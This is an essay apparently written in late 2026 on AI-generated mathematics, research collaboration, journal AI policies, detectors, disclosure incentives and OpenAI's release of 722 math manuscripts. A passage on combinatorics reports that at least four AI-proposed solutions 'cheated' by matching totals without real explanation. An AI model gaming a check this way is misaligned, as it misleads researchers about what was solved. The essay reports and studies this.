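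Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, has stopped taking graduate students because he didn't know how to guarantee them a research career (Weinreich, 2026, *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*). Planning such a career is also getting harder. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that 32 mathematicians who met at Harvard suggested that departments might let applicants for jobs and promotions leave future plans out of their research statements, because research is changing so quickly.

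Weinreich argues in an essay that mathematicians should have nothing to do with AI-generated mathematics, because it takes away the practice that makes people mathematicians. In his view, they value solving problems more than having solutions. They invite each other to speak about whatever they last proved, however minor, and they prize the hardest problems partly because those inspire so much research. A paper certifies that its author has practised the art and completely understood a piece of mathematics, and Weinreich thinks studying AI proofs is no substitute for writing your own.

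Weinreich is especially critical of mathematicians who use AI to explain AI-generated proofs. He compares them to a chess novice who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure to win one game or draw both, but deserves no credit. His example is a blog post in which Tao explained an AI-generated counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, partly by reporting what AI had told him. The comparison seems unfair to Tao, who could presumably answer questions about the explanation, whereas the novice couldn't explain any of the moves.

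Chess also offers a more hopeful comparison, because people still learn the game, often with a computer's help, decades after computers surpassed the best players. But sponsors and spectators pay professional players because they want to watch people play, while universities pay mathematicians partly for their results. Weinreich himself asks why a university would pay someone to prompt a computer. Mathematics could therefore survive as a pastime but lose most of the jobs that let people spend ten years getting good at it.

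### Do researchers now work together less?

A model can do some work that researchers once needed colleagues for, such as writing code or reading an unfamiliar literature. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, looked for signs of this in 117,211 multi-author papers published in *PLOS ONE* between 2018 and 2025. The journal requires each paper to state what each author did, using 14 standard roles. Bianchini and Coroama grouped these roles into six kinds of task and counted how many authors took part in each.

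The study used the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the dividing line. It compared each year with 2022, adjusting for field, team size, experience and international collaboration, and tested whether later years departed from the trend of 2018 to 2021. Fewer authors shared each task than expected from the earlier trend, especially in developing ideas, carrying out the research and writing. Authors also took on a narrower range of tasks, and their tasks overlapped less. These changes were concentrated in newly formed teams, perhaps because people who have worked together before have settled roles.

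The unadjusted averages have hardly changed:

| | 2018–2019 | 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors per paper | 6.62 | 6.23 |
| Share of authors who helped develop ideas and methods | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Share who worked on data and code | 39.9% | 42.6% |
| Share who helped carry out the research | 67.7% | 65.7% |
| Share who helped write | 77.8% | 79.2% |
| Average overlap between two authors' tasks | 52.0% | 51.8% |

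The share of authors who help with the writing has even risen slightly, so the finding depends heavily on the adjustments and on the assumption that earlier trends would have continued without AI. ChatGPT became available to everyone at once, so there are no teams without it to compare against, and the pandemic disrupted collaboration in the middle of the period. Bianchini and Coroama say that the timing alone can't establish a cause. The statements also record only whether someone took part, so an author who wrote half the paper looks the same as one who changed a few words.

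If the effect is real, it isn't clearly bad for a research community. Authors who divide the work more sharply spend less time in meetings. But two people working on the same analysis can notice each other's mistakes long before a referee sees the manuscript, and a team loses that check when it gives the whole analysis to one person and a model.

### What mathematicians do with a machine's proof

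AI's effect on cooperation is easier to see in mathematics, because groups have formed in public around particular AI-generated proofs. These groups digest the proofs, which covers the later of Tao's five stages.

OpenAI's October release included a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist. Number theorists had tried for decades to rule out these zeros, which would have been particularly disruptive exceptions to the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Within weeks, mathematicians were posting simpler versions of the proof. Ben Green of Oxford found an elegant one by talking with OpenAI's Astra model, and said that "no human originality is claimed". Others used AI to improve his version, and Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, cut it to three pages. Barreto said the proof got shorter because he was trying to use more elementary methods. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians are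 starting to compete to find the simplest proof instead of the first one.

The Landau–Siegel work also led to new questions. In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) invited readers to explore the work's connection with an older problem in number theory, and to use AI to improve people's understanding rather than replace it.

The Riemann proof is much longer, but mathematicians started on it just as quickly. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, divides the proof into 14 components. In outline, the argument has three parts:

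1. Certain weighted sums over the prime numbers stay below a bound throughout long ranges of numbers.
2. If the zeta function had a zero with real part greater than ½, these sums would have to break the bound. So there is no such zero.
3. Apart from the negative even numbers, the zeros are arranged symmetrically around real part ½. So there are none with a smaller real part either.

The first part of the proof is the hardest. Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide the day after Alpöge's release and a 265-page version the day after that, which he wrote with Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from such a bound, but it reduces the bound itself to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that also leaves an arithmetic bound unproved. Both accounts explain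 how the proof finishes, but not yet why the first part works.

An unfinished guide can still help a research community. Rubinstein's thirteen numbered hypotheses each give other mathematicians a place to start, much as Lehalle wants a paper to do. Alpöge's files had established that the theorem was true but didn't show anyone where to begin.

The reading edition of Sernau's rewritten proof has about 300,000 lines, roughly four times as many as the compact edition, so a shorter proof isn't necessarily easier to read. Fukui quotes a note on the proof's page saying that no mathematician had read it through.

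On 24 November Anurag Sahay, Will Sawin and Lior Silberman proposed a larger joint effort, a Polymath project whose goals include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that people can read. The name dates from January 2009, when Gowers suggested solving a problem in an open online forum. According to Quanta Magazine, he wanted contributions from "anybody who had anything whatsoever to say about the problem". Within two months the participants had found a new proof of a theorem in combinatorics, which they published under the pseudonym D. H. J. Polymath. The Riemann proof might suit this approach even better, because Lean can check each contribution, so strangers don't have to trust one another's work.

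### Who gets credit for the explanation

Fukui uses the term "understanding debt" for the gap between knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true and understanding why it is true. Like Bessis, he points out that mathematicians get little credit for closing this gap. Publishing under a shared pseudonym makes the lack of credit worse for a student, who needs something to show a hiring committee, although the public discussion records who suggested what.

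Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes that mathematicians define a "motivated explanation" and credit new and compelling ones as they have credited proofs of open problems. He adds that this would help outsiders see what mathematicians contribute. Although an AI model could still write the best explanation, the change would also give more people a reason to work on the same result, because one theorem can have several good explanations but only one first proof.

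Weinreich's proposal avoids this difficulty, though he intends it for mathematics without AI. Anyone who could demonstrate the understanding expected of an author would become a co-owner of the work, even years after publication. Journals would decide how people demonstrate it. A student could then earn a share in an important theorem by mastering it, whether a person or an AI found the proof.

Weinreich admits that the process would take an immense amount of time, since explaining a whole paper to a sceptical audience can fill a graduate course. Co-ownership might also spread credit too evenly. The first person to work out why a proof is true does far more for everyone else than the hundredth person to learn it, but both would be co-owners.

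### Whether the cooperation will last

Other projects try to bring people together around what AI has produced or made possible. *oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) invites everyone from students to professors to improve OpenAI's write-ups and their incomplete citations. *AIM* (Colbrook, 2026) offers a shared list of open problems in applied mathematics, especially for students and early-career researchers. The number of people who take part will be better evidence than the invitations of whether these projects succeed. Most of the 372 results in OpenAI's release are not famous, so they may attract fewer volunteers than famous problems do.

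Even the successful projects may involve less contact between people than they appear to. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who assembled another version of the Landau–Siegel proof, generally doesn't read AI papers himself. He asks a model for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details, and asks again when he gets stuck. Kerr compares this to asking a human author to explain a paper. Asking a model is probably quicker, but an author who answers such questions also learns what readers find confusing and may gain a collaborator.

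The Landau–Siegel proof attracted people to the problem, at least for a few weeks, whereas Thurston's theorems on foliations had caused people to leave the field. One difference is that newcomers to the Landau–Siegel problem could help immediately by simplifying the first proof, which was much more complicated than necessary. A later model might produce the three-page version at its first attempt. Students could still learn from that proof, but they would lose the chance to find it together.

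## What do journals' rules on AI assume a paper is for?

On 19 October 2026 the journal *ESAIM: Probability and Statistics* stopped accepting new manuscripts for three weeks. Its publisher, EDP Sciences, said that submissions across the field had risen substantially, largely because of AI, and that editors and referees were struggling to review them all fairly. Five other probability and statistics journals paused too. According to the Bernoulli Society (2026), one of them, *Bernoulli*, joined out of solidarity, to give editors time to think about AI, and then adopted a new AI policy.

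Editors in many fields have now written policies on AI. They seldom say outright what a paper is for, but they usually give reasons for their rules, and many of those reasons make sense only if papers have a particular purpose.

### More papers, and more AI in them

The preprint server arXiv received about 15,000 papers a month in 2020 and passed 30,000 for the first time in March 2026 (Times Higher Education, *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*). In October it received a record 42,152 (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). By then arXiv had limited each author to two new papers a month because its moderators were struggling to keep up (Gault, 2026), but most authors never come near that rate.

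Journals are under similar pressure. *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026), from the *American Journal of Political Science*, reports that submissions rose 19% in a year and that one scholar submitted six manuscripts within four months. Each scholar may now submit at most three manuscripts in any twelve months, including co-authored ones. The editors don't expect to lose good papers because of the cap, since they know of nobody in recent years who published more than three articles in the journal in a year.

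Heavy use of AI doesn't always mean many more papers. In *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) found signs of AI writing in 25–50% of economics working papers by the summer of 2026. But the submission figures he obtained from conferences and journal editors had grown much less than in machine learning. He suggests that economists got the new tools without a matching supply of new questions and data. They also have to present and defend their work in person, which makes it harder to submit a paper they barely understand.

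The 12% estimate for philosophy comes from Maximilian Noichl of Utrecht University, who explained his method at Daily Nous. He ran a free detector called MELD on 11,957 published papers. MELD is a language model trained on texts known to be written by people or by AI, and it scores how closely a new text resembles each kind. Noichl chose the cutoff score for counting a text as AI so that MELD flagged 1% of the papers from 2021 and 2022. Nearly all of those papers predate ChatGPT, so the flags must almost always be mistakes. MELD's developers report that at this setting it catches 99.7% of the AI texts in their own test collection. Noichl counted any text that seemed to have passed through an AI model, so his 12% includes papers that people wrote themselves and had a model translate or polish.

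The share of papers with some AI text can be much larger than the share of text that AI wrote. Leiter Reports (2026) quotes Julian Nyarko, who checked law review articles with Pangram, a commercial detector. Pangram flagged AI text in 9 of 273 articles from 2025 (3.3%) and 25 of 165 from 2026 (15.2%), but it attributed only 1.1% of the words in the 2026 articles to AI.

Fabricated references are easier to count, because a cited work either exists or it doesn't. A study in *The Lancet*, quoted in Leiter Reports' *Frequency of fabricated references (probably AI generated) in biomedical papers* (2026), found that about one in 2,828 biomedical papers had at least one fabricated reference in 2023. In the first seven weeks of 2026, the rate was one in 277. Most papers still have none, and the study doesn't measure how many other mistakes authors left unchecked.

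### Six sets of rules

The journal *Ethics* published its rules in December 2025, and Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* reproduces them. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* (*BJPS*) followed in October 2026. arXiv and the machine-learning conference ICLR have stated theirs in several announcements.

Two experiments have invited AI work instead of restricting it. Stanford researchers organised Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025 that required every paper to have an AI system as first author. Weinberg (2026) reports in *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027* that the Marc Sanders Foundation is offering a prize in 2027 for essays in the philosophy of mind written with or without AI.

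| | What the rules allow | Reason given | Account the reason fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ethics* | AI text and ideas that the author discloses, but no AI authors | Nobody should take credit for work that isn't theirs, and an AI system can't take responsibility | Credit |
| *BJPS* | Early reading lists, some code and work on AI itself. AI arguments or prose can lead to rejection | People do philosophy for other people, to cultivate understanding | Understanding |
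| arXiv | AI output that the author has checked | Moderators have limited time, and authors answer for what they post | Transmission |
| ICLR 2026 | AI use that authors disclose and answer for | Careless use leads to false claims and invented references | Transmission |
| Agents4Science | AI first authors only | To learn how well AI does research | Competence, but of AI systems |
| Sanders Prize | AI help, which judges aren't told about | Apparently to compare philosophers who use AI with those who don't | Competence, of people working with AI |

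The last column is an inference, and several of the rules fit more than one account.

### "By persons, for persons"

The *BJPS* rules are the strictest for human authors. They strongly discourage using AI to generate arguments, proofs or examples, to summarise other people's work, or to make a manuscript more readable. The more an author uses AI in these ways, the more likely the editors are to reject the paper without sending it to referees. The editors describe philosophy as a discipline "conducted by persons, for persons" that aims at understanding "rather than merely the generation of truths".

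The understanding account supports "for persons" but supports "by persons" less strongly. If a philosopher gets a counterexample from Claude, works out why it succeeds and explains it clearly, her readers understand as much as they would have if she had thought of it herself. The editors need another premise to justify rejecting her paper, and they could use either of two that aren't in the *BJPS* policy. Hadari and Koberda say that authors come to understand their results partly by doing the writing themselves, and the editors who banned AI-authored work from *Philosophy & Public Affairs* say that a journal should identify talented people.

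Its editors defend the policy as a precaution. They expect to revise it as philosophers' opinions settle, and until then they think being too strict is less risky than being too permissive. That is sensible if strictness does little harm, but it may do a good deal of harm to philosophers who write in a second language. The policy's sample declaration is for a paper that ChatGPT translated from German, yet an author who wrote in English and had ChatGPT smooth the sentences risks a desk rejection.

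### AI text as plagiarism

*Ethics* considers it plagiarism for authors to present a chatbot's sentences as their own, or objections they asked it for. Authors may use such material if they say which tool they used and how. They may also have to look for the original source, because the chatbot may be repeating an argument from its training data. The editors compare crediting the chatbot in that case to crediting a colleague with an objection that the colleague was only repeating from Rawls.

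Fritz Allhoff objected in the discussion at Daily Nous that this requires more than philosophers expect of each other. A philosopher may publish an idea that came from a conversation with his wife without mentioning her, or may forget where he got it. Allhoff added that an author can ask ChatGPT for its sources and then look them up. Daniel Weltman doubted that ChatGPT could answer accurately, because training obscures the link between individual sources and outputs.

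If the chatbot is repeating Rawls, the rule protects Rawls's credit. But if it comes up with a new objection, no other person loses credit when the author claims it. Readers instead overestimate the author's ability to find objections, which is a worry about competence. The editors' stated preference for an author's own original ideas, other things being equal, also fits that worry.

The rule is also milder than the word "plagiarism" suggests. Douglas Portmore, the editor-in-chief, said in the same discussion that rewording a sentence with ChatGPT's help is like using a thesaurus, and isn't dishonest even if the author doesn't mention it. The *BJPS*, by contrast, might reject a paper for this. When the philosopher Kenny Easwaran asked about a paper for which Claude had written the code for several diagrams, Portmore thought he should disclose that.

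Both journals also forbid referees to have AI write any part of their reports. One reason is confidentiality, since a referee who uploads a manuscript may lose control over who sees it. Quality is a weaker reason than it used to be. Weinberg quotes a study of quantitative social science in which AI-generated reviews were better than those of well-paid experts on every measure the researchers could construct. The editors of *Ethics* have a reason that would apply even if AI reviews were also better in philosophy. They ask referees for independent opinions based on their own reading, which is close to the role criticism has in the community account. An editor who also wanted a model's opinion could ask for one directly, if authors agreed.

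### Checking papers without asking who wrote them

arXiv has tightened its rules in stages. In *Attention Authors* (2025), its computer science section stopped taking review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. arXiv's explanation, which HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* quotes, was that AI had made such papers "fast and easy to write". Many amounted to little more than an annotated bibliography, The Decoder reports, and arXiv wanted its volunteer moderators to concentrate on making research available quickly.

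In January 2026 arXiv began to require that an established author in the field endorse each first-time submitter. Until then an email address at a reputable institution had been enough, according to Library Learning Space (2026). In May arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who post unchecked AI output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section, wrote that authors are responsible for any errors or plagiarised text that AI puts into their papers (quoted in 404 Media). CERN Courier (2026) describes the evidence arXiv needs for a ban, such as citations to papers that don't exist or a leftover note from the model to fill in the real numbers.

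All of this depends on whether a person checked the text, which matters to a reader who wants reliable information, and not on whether a person or an AI system wrote it. An author who missed a leftover note has probably missed other things, though the note doesn't prove that the results are wrong. A moderator can spot such a note in seconds, but careful, dishonest authors will delete it and look up the references.

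The new rules also partly undo arXiv's original purpose, which was to let authors circulate papers without waiting for referees. Authors now have to wait for referees before posting a computer science review, and banned authors must first have their later papers accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference. The rules save arXiv's moderators time but shift some of the work to referees who are already overloaded.

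ICLR's rules for its 2026 conference similarly let authors use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the output. Papers with extensive undisclosed use faced desk rejection. ICLR explained that such use often leads to false claims and invented references. ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four each.

In its submission policies for 2027, ICLR raises a different problem: many papers come from authors who don't review for the conference. About 20% of the 2026 submissions had no author who was also a reviewer, and ICLR accepted those that went to full review at about half the rate of papers that had one. The organisers expect many more such papers in 2027. They object that these authors take up other researchers' time without reviewing in return, which would be true even if people had written every word. This concern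 comes from the community account.

### Inviting AI on purpose

Agents4Science received more than 300 submissions and accepted 48. AI systems also did the first round of reviewing. A paper with an AI system as first author was unlikely to help anyone get a job, and the organisers mainly wanted to see how well such systems could do research. An unimpressive paper could therefore be as informative as a good one. But people took part in the projects and chose what to submit, so the 48 papers show what people and AI could do together in 2025, rather than what AI could do alone.

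The Sanders Foundation will run its new competition alongside its traditional prize, which is in the same subject and forbids AI help. Each pays $20,000, and *Analytic Philosophy* will publish both winning essays. Entrants to the new competition must remove anything that would reveal whether they used AI, so judges can assess an essay without prejudice for or against AI. Entrants are also on their honour to disclose fully what they used and their prompts.

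Comparing the two winners won't show much about what AI adds. Entrants choose which prize to enter, so the better philosophers may mostly choose the same one. The new prize permits AI but doesn't require it, so a person working alone could win it. Someone could also secretly use AI in the traditional competition. A better test would assign entrants to the two competitions at random, though probably few philosophers would agree to that.

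### Whether editors can detect AI

Noichl accepted a 1% error rate because he wanted to know about the field as a whole, not to make decisions about individual authors. That rate would be a bigger problem for an editor who used MELD to enforce a ban. If 1,000 manuscripts arrived and 120 contained AI text, then at the error rates above MELD would flag nearly all of those 120, plus about nine of the other 880. So about 7% of the authors it flagged would be innocent. Pangram reports wrongly flagging one text in 10,000, and at that rate the editor would accuse one innocent author for about every 11,000 manuscripts.

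These rates come from the detectors' makers, and new AI models may be harder to detect for a while. Noichl also says it is still tricky to tell editing, translation and full generation apart, and the rules often treat them differently. *Ethics* permits AI editing but not unacknowledged AI sentences, and a detector may flag both.

Referees often can't use a detector. Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) advises against it on the grounds that it could breach confidentiality and that detectors' accuracy is questionable. It suggests collecting suspicious passages and sending them to the editor. The *BJPS* forbids both referees and editors to share manuscripts with AI, and mentions Pangram by name. MELD might avoid the confidentiality problem, because anyone with a powerful enough computer can run it without sending the text elsewhere.

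But no detector can find an argument that an author took from AI and wrote up in their own words. The *BJPS* and *Ethics* both care most about where arguments come from, and for that they have to rely on what authors tell them.

### Asking for honesty and then punishing it

Authors tell journals very little about their use of AI. Researchers at Peking University examined more than 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that authors disclosed using AI writing tools in only 76, although 70% of the journals had clear rules about it. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reports that authors disclosed AI use in only about one in 40 of the papers suspected of it.

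The philosopher Michele Loi explains why in an essay that AI models drafted under his direction. Loi (2026), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, argues that journals demand disclosure in a profession that thinks less of those who disclose. The damage to a paper's reception is immediate, and the disclosure stays on the record for good. Authors can usually say less without lying, because the rules are vague:

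- They can decide that their use wasn't "substantial".
- They can forget about early conversations with a model once they have rewritten the text.
- They can compare themselves with someone who accepts everything a model produces, instead of with someone who works without one.
- They can write that they "consulted" AI tools, without saying for what.

Loi cites evidence of the penalty from Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who found in 13 experiments, published in 2025, that people trusted someone less if that person disclosed using AI. Those experiments weren't about referees judging manuscripts, but the *BJPS* makes the penalty explicit in its own policy. It requires a full declaration of AI use, shows it to editors and referees, and warns that more AI use makes rejection more likely.

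Journals would find it hard to punish authors enough to stop them from hiding their use of AI. Suppose a paper has a 20% chance of acceptance if its author doesn't mention AI and 10% if she declares it, and an author who hides it has a 2% chance of being caught. Hiding it gains her a tenth of an accepted paper on average, so the punishment would have to be as bad as losing five accepted papers to cancel the gain (2% of five is a tenth). A retraction takes away only one, though the damage to her reputation could be as bad as losing several more. If AI gave her only an argument, she has almost no chance of being caught, so almost no punishment would be enough.

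Loi adds that the pressure to hide AI use is greatest for the most important papers, because their authors have the most to lose. He presents this as reasoning rather than a finding. It may be partly wrong, since more people examine an important paper, and its author is more likely to be asked how they got the idea.

One way to reduce the penalty is to keep disclosures from the judges, as the Sanders Prize does. A journal could likewise collect disclosures at submission and reveal them only when it publishes the accepted paper. This would suit *Ethics*, which mainly wants credit assigned correctly, but not the *BJPS*, whose editors think AI use is a reason to reject a paper.

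That is why the purpose of a disclosure matters, and Goldsmith-Pinkham asks editors in his own field, economics, what it is. He notes that the medical journal *JAMA* asks authors for the software version and dates of use, as though a reader might want to repeat the work, and also asks them to confirm that they take responsibility. Economics journals disagree about what counts as use. The American Economic Association wants authors to report AI editing, while the *Journal of Labor Economics* asks only about writing and substantial rewriting. Of the 50 leading economics journals he checked, 34 relied on their publisher's policy, which an author could easily miss, and had none of their own.

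Loi argues that philosophers will never agree on what ethical inquiry requires of an author, so authors should archive a record of how they worked and let each reader judge it by their own standards. This would help readers who want to know which ideas were the author's. But someone has to read the record, and a fuller disclosure gives a hostile referee more to object to.

### Rules for people who are still learning

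*Pitt HPS's AI Policy* (Weinberg 2026) reproduces rules that the University of Pittsburgh's Department of History and Philosophy of Science drafted in November 2026 for its graduate students' research papers and dissertations. Students must answer for everything they submit, and the department will treat "this was caused by AI" as making a failing worse. They must fully understand what they are using AI to do and why they can rely on the output. For example, a student may have AI write code for an analysis, but must be able to read the code and explain why the analysis is appropriate.

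The draft is less strict than *Ethics* about where ideas come from. Students normally needn't disclose an informal conversation with AI if they might have had the same conversation with a fellow student. But they may not have AI write or edit their text, apart from things like spelling and grammar, even if they disclose it. The department argues that in philosophy the exact wording of an argument often matters more than its outline, and that students need to learn to write before they can use AI to write well. These reasons are stronger for a dissertation than for a journal article, because practice in writing is much of the point of a dissertation.

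Another of the draft's reasons supports Loi. It warns students that many philosophers don't consider AI-assisted writing legitimate, so using AI to write could count against them when they apply for jobs.

Students who are unsure whether they need to disclose something can check whether Pangram classifies their text as entirely human. A detector does less harm here than at a journal, because students can check their own work before anyone accuses them. A supervisor can enforce the requirement that students understand their work by asking questions. Goldsmith-Pinkham cites an attempt to interview authors about ten papers that ICLR had desk-rejected. Only one group answered every question, and the others struggled or never completed an interview. Those papers were already under suspicion, so the result is weak evidence about authors in general. ICLR couldn't interview authors about 19,525 submissions,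 but a journal that publishes 40 articles a year could question authors for half an hour before accepting each one, which would take 20 hours a year.

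## How does each account judge the same release of AI research?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI put 722 mathematics manuscripts in a public repository on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The manuscripts report solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems in geometry, computer science, algebra and other subjects. OpenAI produced them with an AI model it had not released, the same one whose agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem a month earlier.

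OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model made progress on about 9% of them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) adds that the model mostly received one prompt per problem. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing behind an average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which anyone can subscribe to. The Xena Project found that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error.

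Before releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI approached some mathematicians about setting up an advisory board. They formed an independent one instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which has nine unpaid members, including Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would involve and received more than 600 replies. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which came out a week before the manuscripts, AGMAI asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. It also asks them to release any significant results they do produce as soon as possible, and explains how to do so.

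### What readers received

The transmission account is the most favourable to the release. One manuscript gives a faster way to multiply two square matrices (tables of numbers), which computers do constantly. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps for matrices with n rows. Volker Strassen found a quicker method in the late 1960s, and others later reduced the number of steps to about n to the power 2.373. The new method lowers the exponent to 2.25. If only the exponent mattered, multiplying matrices with a million rows would take about 32 trillion steps instead of 170 trillion, but other factors matter too in practice. Aaronson (2026) reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI proved seven weeks later that no method can have a lower exponent.

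Another manuscript speeds up the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The best methods since the 1960s have taken about n log n steps for n numbers. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives the new figure as roughly n(log n)^0.9999999999999. Even with as many numbers as there are atoms in the observable universe, this would save less than a trillionth of the work. Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to use the new method and knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. He thinks they matter because people who understood the new ideas could do other things with them, some practical.

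Readers first have to get the ideas out of the text. One of the manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture implies that for many problems even a good approximate answer is hard to find. One such problem is dividing the members of a social network into two groups so that as many friendships as possible run between the groups. A fast method is guaranteed to get about 88% of the maximum. If the hardest problems of this kind have no fast solution, as nearly everyone assumes, the conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee more.

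Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She read the manuscript on the night of the release and texted him that it was "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She then asked OpenAI's Astra model what the paper proved about one component, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered throughout the text. So the release passed on knowledge, at least to an expert with an AI model to help her.

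### Which claims had been checked

The sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it includes only errors that somebody noticed on the first day. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, reports OpenAI's warning that results without a formal proof might contain mistakes. More than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, and in some of the others the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. Readers therefore have to look up what kind of check each result has had.

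OpenAI had set itself a higher standard in August with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presented only ten results. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised every argument in Lean. AGMAI asks for formal proofs "as far as possible" and, where formalising a paper would take too long, a clear statement of its status.

For some problems a formal proof isn't enough. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues, 2026) collects 29 open problems, most of which ask what the coefficients of a polynomial count. A simple solved example uses paths from the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid to the top right that go only up or right and never dip below the diagonal. There are five such paths, and the coefficients of the polynomial 1 + 2q + q² + q³ add up to five, which suggests that they count the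 paths in groups. They group the paths by the number of whole squares between each path and the diagonal: one path has none, two have one, one has two and one has three.

Someone could also cheat by putting the five paths in any order and assigning them the numbers 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3, which matches the polynomial but explains nothing. Cainelli and colleagues point out that a Lean proof could confirm that a rule gives the right totals for grids of every size, but a mathematician would still have to judge whether the rule is a real answer.

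OpenAI ran its internal models on these problems and sent back proposed solutions to 21. Cainelli and colleagues consider ten of them genuine and found that at least four relied on some form of cheating. Only one of the 21 was in the October release, so little can be inferred from these figures about the release's error rate. But they show that even if everything in the release had come with a formal proof, some judgment would still have been needed. AI may be able to help with that, since Astra correctly classified all 102 test submissions the team gave it, half of which involved cheating.

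### What the release showed about anyone's ability

OpenAI published the manuscripts as a company, so a hiring committee can't learn much from them about any person. The competence account therefore gives surprisingly little reason to object to the release. Lazar objected that AI-written articles take up places in journals that people need as credentials, but OpenAI's manuscripts didn't take any of those places.

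The problem is with later proofs. In September, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture would have been outstanding evidence of its author's ability. A student who posts a new proof in 2027 will have to show that she didn't get it by rewording OpenAI's. Proofs of other problems will also become weaker evidence if people can buy the necessary computing as part of a subscription. OpenAI says it is working to release the model, so those proofs would probably have become weaker evidence even if it had kept the manuscripts private.

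The release is better evidence about the model, because OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried. Solving 372 problems out of 400 would have been a different achievement from solving 372 out of 4,000. But the number attempted means little unless readers know how hard the problems were. AGMAI therefore asks companies how they chose the problems, and how many others of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve. Outsiders also can't repeat the test, because they don't have access to the model.

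### People already working on the problems

On the credit account, the release should be judged by how it affects people's reasons for working on a problem. Aaronson lists several results that others had spent years approaching. One concerns how many times a computer has to look at its input to answer a yes-or-no question. If a quantum computer needs k looks, an ordinary computer that can make random choices might need k², k³ or more. In 1998 researchers knew only that the largest possible exponent was between 2 and 6. By recent years they had narrowed the range to between 3 and 4, and OpenAI's model showed that the exponent is 4. Under the priority rule, the company gets most of the credit for this result, although other people had done most of the narrowing.

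AGMAI wants companies to search the literature and cite whoever first introduced an idea, even if the model came up with it independently. Moshkovitz found the citations in the Unique Games manuscript "often irrelevant and confusing". OpenAI has promised better citations in future releases.

On this account, though, publishing everything at once was better than publishing slowly. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (AGMAI) announced on 21 September that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. AGMAI describes this as announcing results without details. For the next 15 days, a mathematician close to finishing a proof couldn't tell whether OpenAI already had one. She might have rushed out a poor paper or given up on a problem that was still open.

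The failures may be more useful than the successes to a researcher who wants credit. If the model got nowhere on about 3,600 problems, she should look there first. OpenAI says it published statistics about the number of problems it attempted. A full list of those problems, with a note on how far the model got with each, would help her most. The list would soon go out of date, since a later model might solve many of the problems.

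Cainelli and colleagues divide the credit for AI-generated results among three groups: those who choose the problems and set up and run the search, those who train the model, and those who digest the results and explain them to others. They want mathematicians to value the first and third more.

### What anyone came to understand

A day after the release, Aaronson wrote that it appeared no human had understood "just about *any* of these proofs yet". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion". By Heidari and Mohseni's standard, none of the results were understood, and only those with sound formal proofs were verified.

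But an expert can learn something from a proof long before she understands it. Moshkovitz saw that the Unique Games proof used a strange recursive code (a way of writing information with built-in redundancy) instead of either of the two she would have expected. She thought there might be another proof using a code she considers more natural, so by the end of the first evening she had a question to work on. Experts got further with the Landau–Siegel proof, which Green and Barreto simplified within weeks. But these are two of the most famous problems in the release, and perhaps nobody will study the other 370 as closely.

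According to AGMAI, a company that releases work nobody understands should help pay for people to understand it, with mathematicians directing the effort and existing nonprofit institutions distributing the money. AGMAI also calls for companies to release the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for every result. OpenAI published ten such summaries and promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on major results produced by AI.

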